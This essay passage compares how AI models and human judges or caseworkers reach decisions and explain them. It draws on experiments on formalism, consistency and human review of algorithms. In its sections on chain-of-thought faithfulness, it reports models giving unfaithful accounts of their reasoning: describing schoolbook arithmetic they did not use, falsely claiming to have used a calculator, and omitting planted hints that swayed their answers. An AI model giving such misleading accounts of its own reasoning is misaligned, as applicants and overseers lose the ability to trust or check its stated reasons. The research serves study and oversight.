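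One suggested remedy was to encourage judges to write opinions explaining their decisions. This could help even if the opinions don't state the real causes of the decisions, because a judge who can't find a lawful justification for her first intuition has a reason to reconsider it.

The best-known study of irrelevant influences on judges, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), examined parole decisions in Israel. It divided each day into sessions separated by two food breaks. Prisoners won about 65% of cases at the start of a session, but the rate gradually fell to nearly zero before returning to about 65% after the break. The data covered more than 1,000 decisions by eight judges over 50 days, according to Columbia Business School's *How extraneous factors impact judicial decisionmaking* (2011). National Geographic's *Justice is served, but more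 so after lunch* adds that the figures for the end of a session are based on fewer cases, and that on most days the rate did not quite reach zero.

A judge would not cite an approaching lunch break as a reason for refusing parole. But the researchers did not assign cases to times at random, so the decline in favourable rulings before breaks may have another cause. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that the boards tended to hear prisoners without lawyers at the end of a session, and that these prisoners win less often. Danziger and his colleagues replied that the pattern persisted when they took legal representation into account. Andreas Glöckner later used simulations to show that sensible planning could explain at least part of the drop. Favourable rulings take longer, so judges who avoid starting a long case just before a break will make fewer of them at that point. The parole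 data are therefore weaker evidence that people misreport their reasons than the switched photographs are.

### How a model added 36 and 59

Researchers can directly examine some of a language model's computations. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models, added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the method taught in schools (adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens) rather than the one it had used.

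Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own method for doing the arithmetic. Nisbett and Wilson similarly thought that people often take their explanations from their culture.

The model gave that explanation after it had answered. Many newer models write out their reasoning first (a "chain of thought"), so the text can at least influence the answer. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes technical research, describes both faithful and unfaithful examples. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the square root of 0.64, its internal activity showed that it computed the square root of 64, as it had written. When it was asked for the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation,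 though their method could have missed one.

The method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, and the published examples are ones where it worked. In 2025, a person needed a few hours to interpret the results for a prompt of tens of words, so a benefit office could not have checked whole case files this way.

### Hints that models leave out

A test that is easier to run resembles Nisbett and Wilson's experiments on students. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint towards one answer, such as a remark that the user favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint presumably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

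In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether two models trained to reason before answering acknowledged hints that had changed their answers. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, so length is not evidence of faithfulness.

Young extended the test to 12 models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of six types of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 of them. The models' acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and depended more on training method and model family than on size. The overall rate was 53.9% for hints that appealed to the user's opinion and 35.5% for consistency hints.

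Young's comparison of chains of thought with final answers matters more to the benefit applicant. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the influence in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and then suppress it. The final answers may instead omit it because they are short summaries, and a keyword search can't show which explanation is right. Either way, an applicant who receives only the final answer would miss most of the acknowledgements. An office that uses such a model should therefore keep the chain of thought and disclose it on appeal.

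The percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen and colleagues' test, but *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports that the model described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. In earlier work that Young cites, three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Results from 2025 and early 2026 also don't show how newer models behave.

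*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions, without planted hints, which may seem artificial. Models sometimes gave the same answer to two contradictory questions and argued for it differently each time. In the same way, a model might agree in one run that the flat was the applicant's main home, agree in another that her mother's house was, and argue well for both. Models trained to reason still did this, but less often.

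The 25% and 90% figures for models can't be compared directly with the 26% for the switched photographs, because the tasks have little in common and none of these experiments gave people and models the same decision with the same hidden influence. But the results give some support to the legal scholar Aziz Huq's doubt that machines are more opaque than people. People and models can both give a fluent explanation that omits what influenced their decision, and at least some models now report a planted influence most of the time.

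### The benefit case with one fact changed

An office can test a model's reasons by changing one fact and running the model again, without trusting its explanations or looking inside it. Anthropic's researchers did this with the cosine problem. They told the model that someone had already worked out an answer by hand, and the model's reasoning led to that answer. When they suggested a different answer, the reasoning led to that one instead. In the square root problem, the model found that the square root of 64 is 8 whatever they suggested.

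Suppose the benefit office uses a language model, and the file contains the applicant's letter about her sick mother. A colleague has also left a note in the file saying "I'd grant this one". The model grants the benefit and gives the mother's illness as its reason. Because a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, the office runs each version of the file 20 times, with these invented results:

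| Version of the file | Grants in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 17 |
| Letter says she stays there because she likes the area | 5 |
| No note from the colleague | 9 |
| Different surname | 17 |

The mother's illness clearly affected the decision, so the stated reason was a real cause. The surname had no effect. The colleague's note had a large effect but was missing from the model's stated reasons, so the explanation was true but incomplete. The office now knows that it should keep such notes out of the file.

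The one-number classifier described earlier always gives the same score for the same input, so a single rerun of each version is enough. Replacing the mother's illness with a liking for the area leaves the score unchanged, so if the office claimed in its refusal letter to have considered the illness, that claim would be false. Changing four nights away to three reverses the refusal, so the number of nights was a real cause of the refusal.

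Reruns can mislead when two facts are each enough for the result. Suppose the model would grant the benefit if the mother were ill or if the applicant kept all her belongings in the flat, and both are true. Removing only one fact doesn't change the result, so each seems irrelevant until the office removes both. A rerun also tests only the facts that somebody thinks to change. The office must also have kept the complete file and the exact version of the model, since rerunning an updated model would test a different system from the one that made the decision.

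Nobody can rerun a caseworker's decision this way. If her manager gives her the same file with a different surname, she will remember the first one. The office could send different versions to many caseworkers, as psychologists do, but it would learn only what influences caseworkers in general, not whether the surname influenced her decision in this case. The ability to rerun a decision is therefore a difference in kind between people and models, and it favours the model.

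### Reasons that cause and reasons that justify

In an April 2026 lecture, the law professor Eric Posner said that AI systems can't reliably explain their reasoning, because it is unclear whether the reasons they give are the ones behind their decisions. He considered this one of the obstacles to replacing human judges. But he also described a gap between how courts publicly justify their decisions and how they actually make them, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. Because human judges' stated reasons can also differ from their actual ones, the unreliability of AI explanations is a weaker argument for preferring human judges.

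It also raises the question of what legal reasons are for. A reason causes a decision if, at least normally, the decider would have been less likely to reach it without that reason, and it justifies the decision if it shows that the law supports it. Suppose a caseworker grants the benefit because the applicant reminds her of her sister, but writes that the applicant keeps her belongings in the flat and is away only while her mother is ill. The resemblance caused the decision, but the belongings and the illness may still justify it. A tribunal that checked the facts and the law would have no reason to overturn it.

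When a question has a correct answer, as the question of which home is someone's "main home" officially does, it is often enough for the stated reasons to justify the decision. A person can check those reasons against the file without knowing how the caseworker or the model reached the decision. Reasons that read well but don't show how the decision was made are then much less worrying than reasons that get the facts or the law wrong.

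The cause of a decision matters more when the law forbids a particular motive. If an official refuses a claim because of the applicant's ethnic origin but cites only the nights away, the written reasons might justify a refusal, but the decision is still discriminatory. The cause also matters when the official has discretion. If the office "may" pay for three extra months, there are good reasons both to pay and to refuse, so an official can favour whom she likes and justify every decision. Comparing her decisions across many files might reveal this. If a model makes the decisions, the office can also change the surname on a file and see whether the result changes.

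### Questions, commitments and penalties

A tribunal can cross-examine a caseworker and might discover that she never read the letter or misunderstood the rule. It is less likely to discover an influence she doesn't know about. The shoppers in the stocking experiment denied the effect of position even when interviewers suggested it. A tribunal can question a language model too, but direct questions can also fail to reveal how it reached an answer, as they did with the model that described carrying the 1. In both cases, the answers are most useful when someone can check them against other evidence.

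A person can also commit herself to a reason. If the caseworker writes that nursing a parent counts as a temporary absence, the next applicant who nurses a parent can hold her to it. The reason then constrains later decisions, even if it played no part in the first one. A model that doesn't retain its earlier rulings can't do this unaided, but an office can include those rulings in the model's instructions and rerun cases to test whether it follows them. The commitment would then be the office's, which is arguably better in public administration anyway, since caseworkers leave and applicants expect the same treatment from their successors.

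Penalties are harder to replace. A caseworker has a motive to be honest because she can lose her job for knowingly writing a false reason. An office can retrain a model or stop using it, but the model probably has nothing to lose, and this could remain true however accurate models become. Penalties mainly deter lying, though, and the people who explained why they preferred a face they had rejected were not lying. The law can also penalise the office for false or unlawful reasons in its letters, whether a person or a model drafted them, which would give the office a motive to check them.

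## Experiments in which people and models apply the same rule

Researchers can also ignore stated reasons, give people and models the same rule and the same cases, and compare their rulings. This is the most direct way to find out whether a machine decides differently from a person. The comparison is fair only if both answer the same question, and a 2023 experiment shows how easily a developer can get that wrong.

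### Facts recorded without the rule

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, examined a shortcut for building classifiers. A developer asks people to record the relevant facts and has a program apply the rule to their answers, instead of asking people whether something breaks the rule. They invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a code for dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Anything with at least one of three listed features, such as high sugar content in a meal, broke the rule. They collected 2,000 photographs or comments for each rule and recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. For each item, 20 people said only which features were present. Another 20 read the rule and said whether the item broke it, then chose the features that justified their answer.

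The people who only listed facts in effect found more violations, although the two methods should give the same result. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The gap was most noticeable in debatable cases. The two groups gave significantly different verdicts on 38% of all the meals and 63% of the meals whose features people disagreed about.

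People seem to give an item the benefit of the doubt when they know they are judging whether it breaks a rule. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people expect a mistake to do more harm when they are judging than when they are describing. Someone who wrongly calls a dog large has only misdescribed it, while someone who wrongly finds a violation may harm its owner. Telling the people who described items what the facts were for, such as deciding whether clothes suited an office or school, did not remove the difference.

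The researchers then trained classifiers on each set of answers and tested them against people's verdicts on new items. Those trained on the factual answers were less accurate and more likely to report a violation where people saw none. Training on the factual answers reduced accuracy about as much as discarding between 50% and 95% of the training data. The classifiers are now old and the participants were not officials, but the finding about people does not depend on the type of model.

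A benefit office could make the same mistake. An employee records that the applicant sleeps elsewhere on most nights, and a program refuses her claim, although the employee might have hesitated to say that the flat was no longer her main home. The result is harsh because one party records the facts and another applies the rule. A clerk who applied the rule mechanically to someone else's checklist would produce the same harshness, while a language model that reads the rule and the file together avoids at least this source of it.

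### The war-crimes appeal

The best-known comparison of a language model with judges reuses an older experiment on judges alone. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave each of 32 US federal judges one of four versions of a war-crimes appeal. The versions varied in whether the lower court's decision agreed with a weak precedent and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic. According to the paper, the judges spent 55 minutes on the case, which came from a real international tribunal and depended on one easily understandable issue of law.

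Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but not the defendant's characteristics, so they did not faithfully explain what had influenced the group's decisions.

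The experiment had only about 16 judges for each defendant, so a single judge changes the rate by six percentage points. The effect of sympathy was large enough to detect anyway, but the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of precedent.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that human judges (31, by the paper's count) had also decided. The original case came from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran tried and failed to prompt the model to decide more like a judge. They called it a formalist, meaning that it decided by the stated law alone, without regard to sympathy or the justice of the result.

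Law students had taken the same test, and they also followed precedent rather than sympathy. This matters more for comparing people and machines than the headline result does, because if students decide as GPT-4o did, formalism can't be a trait that separates machines from humans. The experienced judges in this test were less formalist than both the students and GPT-4o.

Rapoport (2025), writing with a federal judge, reports that the judges and the model received a packet of facts, briefs, and summaries of the lower court's opinion and the statute. Using the packet made the comparison fair but excluded much of what appeal judges normally do, such as questioning lawyers and reading the full record. Thirty-one judges are a small sample of federal judges, but a thousand runs of GPT-4o all come from one model. The runs can show very precisely how GPT-4o treats this file while providing little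 evidence about other models.

### A car accident and two kinds of law

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, published their analysis plan and then gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. The accident had happened in one state and both parties lived in another, so the judge had to choose which state's law to apply. Wyoming courts follow a rule and apply the law of the place where the accident happened, while South Dakota courts follow a standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The researchers created eight versions of the case by varying which of these courts the judge sat in, whether the accident was in Kansas or Nebraska, and which party was more sympathetic.

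Klerman and Spamann report that judges applied the law that the rule required about 77% of the time but followed the standard less than half the time, which is worse than choosing between the two states' laws at random. In a later summary, *Law Matters Less Than We Thought* (2023), they explain that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to choose the law of the place of the accident anyway. They also found some bias towards plaintiffs. In a 2021 draft, they report that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap.

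Sympathy had no detectable effect in this experiment, which had almost twice as many judges as the one on the war-crimes appeal. The claim that sympathy sways judges and not machines therefore needs qualifying. Perhaps a defendant accused of war crimes provokes stronger feelings than a careless driver. The earlier effect may also have been partly due to chance.

Posner and Saran gave the accident case to several models in a follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026). GPT-5 reportedly scored 100% and the judges 52%, with some other models near 50%. According to the University of Chicago Law School's account of his April 2026 lecture, Posner said that judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules without a mistake.

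A judge who applies the wrong state's law under Wyoming's rule has fairly clearly made a mistake. Mistakes are harder to identify under South Dakota's standard, because a judge who seems to depart from the law may be using the discretion it leaves her. Posner and Saran acknowledge this but, like Klerman and Spamann, count every departure as an error. The 52% therefore combines failures to follow a rule with choices that some lawyers would defend, and it does not show how much better the judges did under the rule.

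A score near 50% is ambiguous for a model too. The model could be guessing, or it could always be applying the law of the place of the accident, which would make it right in every Wyoming case and wrong in every South Dakota case. Only separate scores for the two courts could distinguish this rigid, predictable model from a useless one that guessed.

A perfect score on this problem doesn't imply that models make no legal errors. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. They averaged 72% on factual correctness but less than 40% on legal reasoning. The examiners found "cardinal errors" even in routine statutory interpretation, and said one answer "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Choosing between two states is a much narrower task than finding the relevant provisions and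 writing a ruling. The Polish result may also be out of date, because better models have since appeared, but it shows that a model can write like a formalist and still get the law wrong.

### Law or justice, but seldom a balance

In both appeals, the researchers assumed that the judge ought to ignore sympathy. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, studied a harder problem, in which a legal rule conflicts with justice in the particular case. They ran six experiments using short written cases and collected about 50,000 decisions from laypeople, legal professionals (including judges) and three models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

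People balanced law and justice. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by justice. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents affected people but had little effect on the models. The models became somewhat less formalist when prompted to consider sympathy for the parties, or when asked to predict what a judge would decide instead of deciding themselves, but they remained far more rigid than people.

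The weak effect of precedents may be compatible with the war-crimes appeal, where precedent strongly affected GPT-4o. In the appeal, precedent was part of the law that the model had to apply. Precedents should matter less when a model already follows a clear rule, whether earlier courts followed that rule or bent it.

Suppose the invented benefit ends after 13 weeks' absence. One applicant returns a day late because of her mother's funeral, and another returns four months late for the same reason. A decider who only follows the rule would refuse both, and one who only considers hardship might grant both. A caseworker who balances the rule against hardship could excuse one day but not four months, because a longer delay needs a stronger excuse. A model that follows either law or justice, depending on its instructions, can't make that distinction, even if it applies each one sensibly.

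Katz found something similar in contract disputes. According to Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law*, people sometimes waived their contractual rights and even shared losses when the other party was in genuine hardship. GPT-4o almost never shared losses, and treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally right. Both the people and the model were free to be generous, so the model's strictness went beyond following an instruction to apply the law.

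Still, the experiments don't show that a model can't balance competing considerations. An office could tell a model how much weight to give hardship, or show it past decisions that balanced them well. Katz and Zamir's prompts only partly shifted their three models' decisions, which suggests that this would be difficult with those models. Instructing a model this way would also move much of the judgment to whoever wrote the instructions, as Coan and Surden argue.

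### Consistency and the average judge

Katz and Zamir also found that the models' decisions varied much less than people's. Unwanted variation between decisions on the same case, called noise, is a serious defect in a legal system because it makes an applicant's result depend on which caseworker handles her case. The models' lower noise is therefore an advantage, though it is easy to mistake for accuracy.

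*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a study from the University of Haifa, takes that step. It compared sentences from versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average. The study concludes that well-prompted models can give more accurate sentences than human judges. It acknowledges that the correct sentence is unknown, but argues that a model that does better than the judges on this measure is closer to any plausible correct answer.

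A model can come closer to the judges' average sentence than a typical judge does without considering the case. Suppose five judges give sentences of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years. Their average is 6, and they deviate from it by 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4 years, or 2.4 on average. A model that gives 7 years in every case, without using the file, deviates by only 1.

Whether the model is more accurate depends on the right sentence, if there is one:

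| Right sentence | Judges' average error | Model's error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4.0 | 5 |
| 4 years | 2.8 | 3 |
| 6 years | 2.4 | 1 |
| 8 years | 2.8 | 1 |

The model does worse than the average judge if the right sentence is two or four years, both plausible, since a judge chose each. Closeness to the average is evidence of accuracy only if the judges' mistakes roughly cancel out. That might happen if each judge errs independently, some towards harshness and others towards leniency, but not if most judges share a bias, such as treating a certain type of victim as less credible.

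People can also get closer to the average without a machine. If the five judges worked in pairs and each pair took the midpoint of its members' sentences, the average deviation over all ten possible pairs would fall from 2.4 to 1.4. The Haifa result therefore supports using some method to reduce disparity in sentencing, such as a model, a panel or a guideline.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found a similar gap between consistency and correctness in more recent models. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro graded legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and people graded the same work. The models agreed with each other much more than the people did about how comprehensive the reasoning was (0.41 against 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement). But each model's grades correlated only weakly with the human consensus (0.16 to 0.33). The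 paper sums this up as "reliability is not validity". However, the people agreed so little that there was hardly a consensus for any grader to match.

Models are also less consistent than repeated runs of one version suggest. Carissa Chen put 100 questions about the ordinary meaning of legal words to 16 commercial models, in more than 800,000 queries, according to Harvard Law School. The answers changed over time and in response to irrelevant remarks. For example, telling a model that red is the best colour in the world affected its answer to whether a tomato is a vegetable. Chen concluded that the models don't read as an ordinary person does.

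She argued that a person would probably give the same answer about the tomato six months later. That is likely for tomatoes but less certain for harder questions. Irrelevant words also affect people, as shown by the students who named Tide after memorising "ocean-moon". Lawrence Lessig, who moderated the discussion of her work, wondered whether the instability came from the way companies deploy language models rather than from the models themselves. A court could reduce some of this instability by keeping a fixed version of a model, but irrelevant remarks could still affect that version's answers.

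Chen's findings and Katz and Zamir's are about different kinds of variation. A benefit office that runs one model with one prompt will probably treat similar applicants more alike than forty caseworkers would, but changing the model or rewording the prompt may change the results for everyone at once. An applicant who meets a harsh caseworker may do better with a colleague on appeal, because caseworkers' errors differ, but asking the same model again would not help her because it would repeat its error.

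### A test with a known answer

A task gives better evidence of accuracy when the researchers know the answer and the deciders don't. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman 2026) took real contracts and hid a term that the parties had negotiated, typically one that said what would happen if some event occurred. People and language models saw the rest of the contract and a situation in which the missing term would matter, and had to predict what the term said. Laypeople were right about half the time, twice the rate expected from chance. Law students did slightly better, practising lawyers were right 59% of the time, and language models were right 88% of the time.

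Arbel and Hoffman also tested how the models predicted the hidden terms. When they withheld the contract, accuracy fell, and when they rewrote other terms to favour one side, the predictions moved accordingly. They estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals and one-third from the wording of the particular contract. The models were almost always right when the hidden term was commercially normal, but only about 60% of the time when it was unusual, which was still better than every group of people.

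This is a stronger result than closeness to an average, because the predictions could be checked against a term the parties had actually written. But it measures prediction, and a ruling often requires something else. There is no existing answer to predict when deciding whether the applicant's flat is her "main home". The models also did worse on unusual contracts. If they lean towards what is typical in benefit cases too, they may do worse for people in unusual circumstances.

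### Whether machines are formalist as such

Much of the evidence for formalism comes from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which their developers have since replaced. Developers have also released models newer than GPT-5. If formalism were a general property of language models, it should appear across different models and tasks, but the newer evidence is mixed.

Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tested whether models consider only a rule's wording or also its purpose. In one scenario, a restaurant bans dogs to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers. A visitor who brings a well-behaved service dog violates the rule's wording but not its purpose, while one who brings a squawking parrot violates its purpose but not its wording. Other scenarios involved shoes in a flat, shooting wild animals and, like Hart's example,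 vehicles in a park. The researchers asked 115 people and four models to rate, from 1 to 7, whether each character had broken the rule.

A rule's text and purpose both influenced how people and all four models applied it. The models might have memorised answers to published examples, so the researchers also wrote new examples after the models' training data ended. In the new examples, people unexpectedly relied slightly less on the rule's text, and so did every model.

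An August 2026 revision raised the number of models tested to 13. In one of the added experiments, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3 answered under different prompts and with the rating scale reversed. Their average ratings still correlated closely with people's (median about 0.91, minimum 0.775). The models' ratings usually varied less than people's, even though the researchers had chosen settings to make the variation as similar as possible.

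These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model applies only the literal wording of a rule, but they don't contradict Katz and Zamir. Asking what a ban on dogs is for is a way of interpreting the ban, whereas someone who excuses a breach because the result would be unjust accepts that the rule applies and declines to enforce it. A model can interpret a rule in light of its purpose and then apply it to everyone without excusing anyone. That is still formalism as Posner and Saran mean it, but it is much less crude than the hand-coded program's.

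The same researchers also tested the effect of time. In earlier data, people who had to answer within four seconds gave more weight to a rule's purpose, and less to its text, than people who had to wait fifteen seconds. Models' responses to similar instructions were mixed, and some ignored them. When allowed to reason for longer, most models showed no detectable change, but Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-oss, an open model from OpenAI, gave purpose more weight, the opposite of the pattern in people.

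In his lecture, Posner said the models are formalist because they learn from the "official story" in judges' published opinions, which leave out the motives and pressures behind the decisions. The war-crimes judges fit this explanation, since their written reasons suggest that precedent mattered and the defendant did not. But *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (Arbel 2025), which compared people with models in more than 10,000 simulated judgments of what is reasonable, found that some models depart from the official story. In deciding whether someone had been negligent, both people and models gave more weight to what people commonly do than to whether a precaution was worth its cost, although textbooks teach the economic test. The models generally responded to the same factors as people but often weighted them differently, and their ability varied.

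Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, argues that models take different views of breach of contract, so that choosing a model is itself a legal judgment. He works for a company that sells legal software, but the unequal scores in *Silicon Formalism* also suggest that models judge differently from one another. Formalism therefore looks like a tendency of certain models, prompts and tasks. It is a difference in degree from experienced judges, and some human deciders resemble the models more than they resemble those judges.

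### Fault or virtue

Posner and Saran ask whether following the law more closely made GPT-4o a better judge or a worse one. They think the answer may depend less on progress in AI than on old disputes in legal philosophy. In a Washington Post column excerpted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, Jason Willick similarly concludes that the result shows human judges are either fallible or wise, and that these may be the same thing.

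The case for departing from the law is that legislators write rules in general terms and can't foresee every situation, so a judge who never bends a rule will sometimes reach a result the legislators would have hated. Posner adds that law students are formalists too and asks, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Most people would not, mainly because students lack experience, but that doesn't show that students are wrong to follow precedent or that experience gives judges a better sense of when to ignore it.

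However, a judge who bends the law for one person treats the next one unequally. The war-crimes judges were deciding a question of law, to which how sympathetic the defendant seemed was irrelevant, yet it apparently influenced the outcome. No judge mentioned it, so the losing side would have had nothing to object to on a further appeal. Sympathy also tends to favour people who resemble the judge or can afford a lawyer who presents them well.

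Much of this disagreement disappears once we separate the reasons for departing from the law. A defendant's likeability is a poor reason to change the answer to a legal question, so it was probably good that it didn't affect GPT-4o's decisions in the war-crimes appeal. The hardship that a rule causes in a particular case is a better reason, so the models' neglect of it in Katz and Zamir's experiments is more worrying. For the clause on three extra months' payment, the law itself requires the decider to consider hardship, so ignoring it is a mistake even by formalist standards.

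People's views on this may also change as courts use more AI. *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* contrasts "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgment, with "codified justice". It predicts that AI will encourage a shift towards codified justice, and benefit from it, by offering efficiency and at least the appearance of impartiality. If so, the public may come to see a judge's mercy as a fault, even if no one has shown that the merciful decisions were wrong.

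Posner said in his lecture that in cases close enough to go either way, he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". A coin toss involves no judgment, sympathy or sense of justice, and it is no more accurate when a human does it, so his preference must be about who decides.

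## What happens when a person is required to review a machine's decision

Legislators who don't want to leave a decision to a machine usually let the machine propose an answer and require a person to approve it. To improve the results, the reviewer has to notice when the machine is wrong and accept its answer when it is right. A real difference between human and machine judgment doesn't guarantee that the reviewer can do either. For example, a caseworker who knows what it is like to nurse a parent may still be unable to tell which of a classifier's refusals are mistakes.

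*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies, including laws, bills and guidance documents, on how people should supervise algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and ten of those concern risk-scoring tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. The other seven require "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines "meaningful" precisely. They suggest that a reviewer should understand how the algorithm works, be free to disagree with it, and consider all other relevant information.

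Green objects that people can't do the supervising these policies expect of them, and that the policies still make it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems, because a human appears to be in charge.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a model decides 100 benefit claims and gets 80 right. A caseworker reviews all of them and changes 20. Eight of her changes correct errors, and the other 12 make right decisions wrong. After her review, 76 claims are right (80 + 8 − 12).

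She is better than chance at finding mistakes. The model is wrong in one file out of five, so 20 files picked at random would contain about four errors, while the 20 she changed contained eight. But when the only options are to grant or refuse, every change either corrects an error or introduces one. Her changes therefore reduce the total number of errors only if the model was wrong in more than half of the files she changed, and it was wrong in only 40% of them.

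| What the reviewer changes | Errors mended | Errors made | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| 20 files at random | 4 | 16 | 68 |
| 20 files, as in the example | 8 | 12 | 76 |
| 20 files, most of them errors | 12 | 8 | 84 |
| 10 files, only where she is sure | 7 | 3 | 84 |

The last row shows that a reviewer can do more good by intervening less, if her confidence is a reasonable guide to when she is right.

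Her task gets harder as the model improves. Let a be the share of claims the model gets right, d the share of its wrong answers that she changes, and f the share of its right answers that she changes. Her review then alters the accuracy by

gain = (1 − a) × d − a × f

In the example, d is 0.40 (8 of 20) and f is 0.15 (12 of 80), so the gain is 0.08 − 0.12 = −0.04. If the model were right in only 60 claims and she overturned right and wrong decisions at the same rates, she would correct 16 errors and introduce 9, raising the number of correct decisions to 67. If it were right in 95, she would correct 2 and introduce about 14, lowering the number to about 83. Her review helps when the model's accuracy is below about 73% and hurts above that. A review requirement that improves decisions today could therefore make them worse than they would be without review once the office buys a better model,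 even if the caseworkers work as before.

This arithmetic treats all mistakes as equally bad. If the eight errors she corrected were wrongful refusals and the 12 she made were payments to people who narrowly failed to qualify, the office might prefer her 76 correct decisions to the model's 80. The arithmetic also requires each claim to have a right answer, and there may not be one when the official has discretion.

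### Trusting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias can lead to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which she follows its advice despite evidence against it. A caseworker makes an error of omission if she never opens a file that the system didn't flag. She makes an error of commission if she reads the letter about the sick mother, sees that it undermines the refusal, and signs the refusal anyway because the system recommended it.

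Police have made errors of commission when using facial recognition. According to Green, officers in London judged three times as many of a live system's matches to be correct as actually were. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong.

People can rubber-stamp a machine's output, or approve it without really considering it, even when they have no false beliefs about the machine. A caseworker with 200 files may know that the classifier makes mistakes but have no time to look for them. She may also find it safer to agree. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses a natural experiment in which American bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the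 judge's liability for a mistake. This resembles the "flight from responsibility" that French legislators feared in the 1970s. If Albright is right, telling judges more about the algorithm's error rate won't solve the problem, because they aren't overestimating the algorithm.

People also reject good advice. Green reports that judges in several parts of the United States have frequently overruled recommendations to release defendants, which increased the number in detention. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score, so their review added racial bias to the decisions.

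Automation bias and bad overrides can occur in the same office, or even in the same person. A reviewer who can't tell good recommendations from bad will accept some bad ones and reject some good ones. Warning her that the machine is fallible might make her override it more often without helping her choose which recommendations to reject, or it might have no effect. Solove and Matsumi's *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* cites an experiment in which the warnings about COMPAS that Wisconsin's Supreme Court required in the *Loomis* case had no significant effect on participants' decisions.

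### Judges who overrule risk scores

*Judging Risk*, an article on how Virginia judges use risk scores, reports that Virginia was the first American state to build risk assessment into its sentencing guidelines so that the lowest-risk drug and property offenders could receive alternative sentences. The scores are only advisory. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges responded to the scores but departed from the recommendations in systematic ways. The researchers detected neither a gain in public safety nor a fall in imprisonment. The state had explicitly told judges that the tool was meant to reduce the prison population, according to a summary of a lecture by Stevenson published by Harvard's data science initiative (HDSI, 2021).

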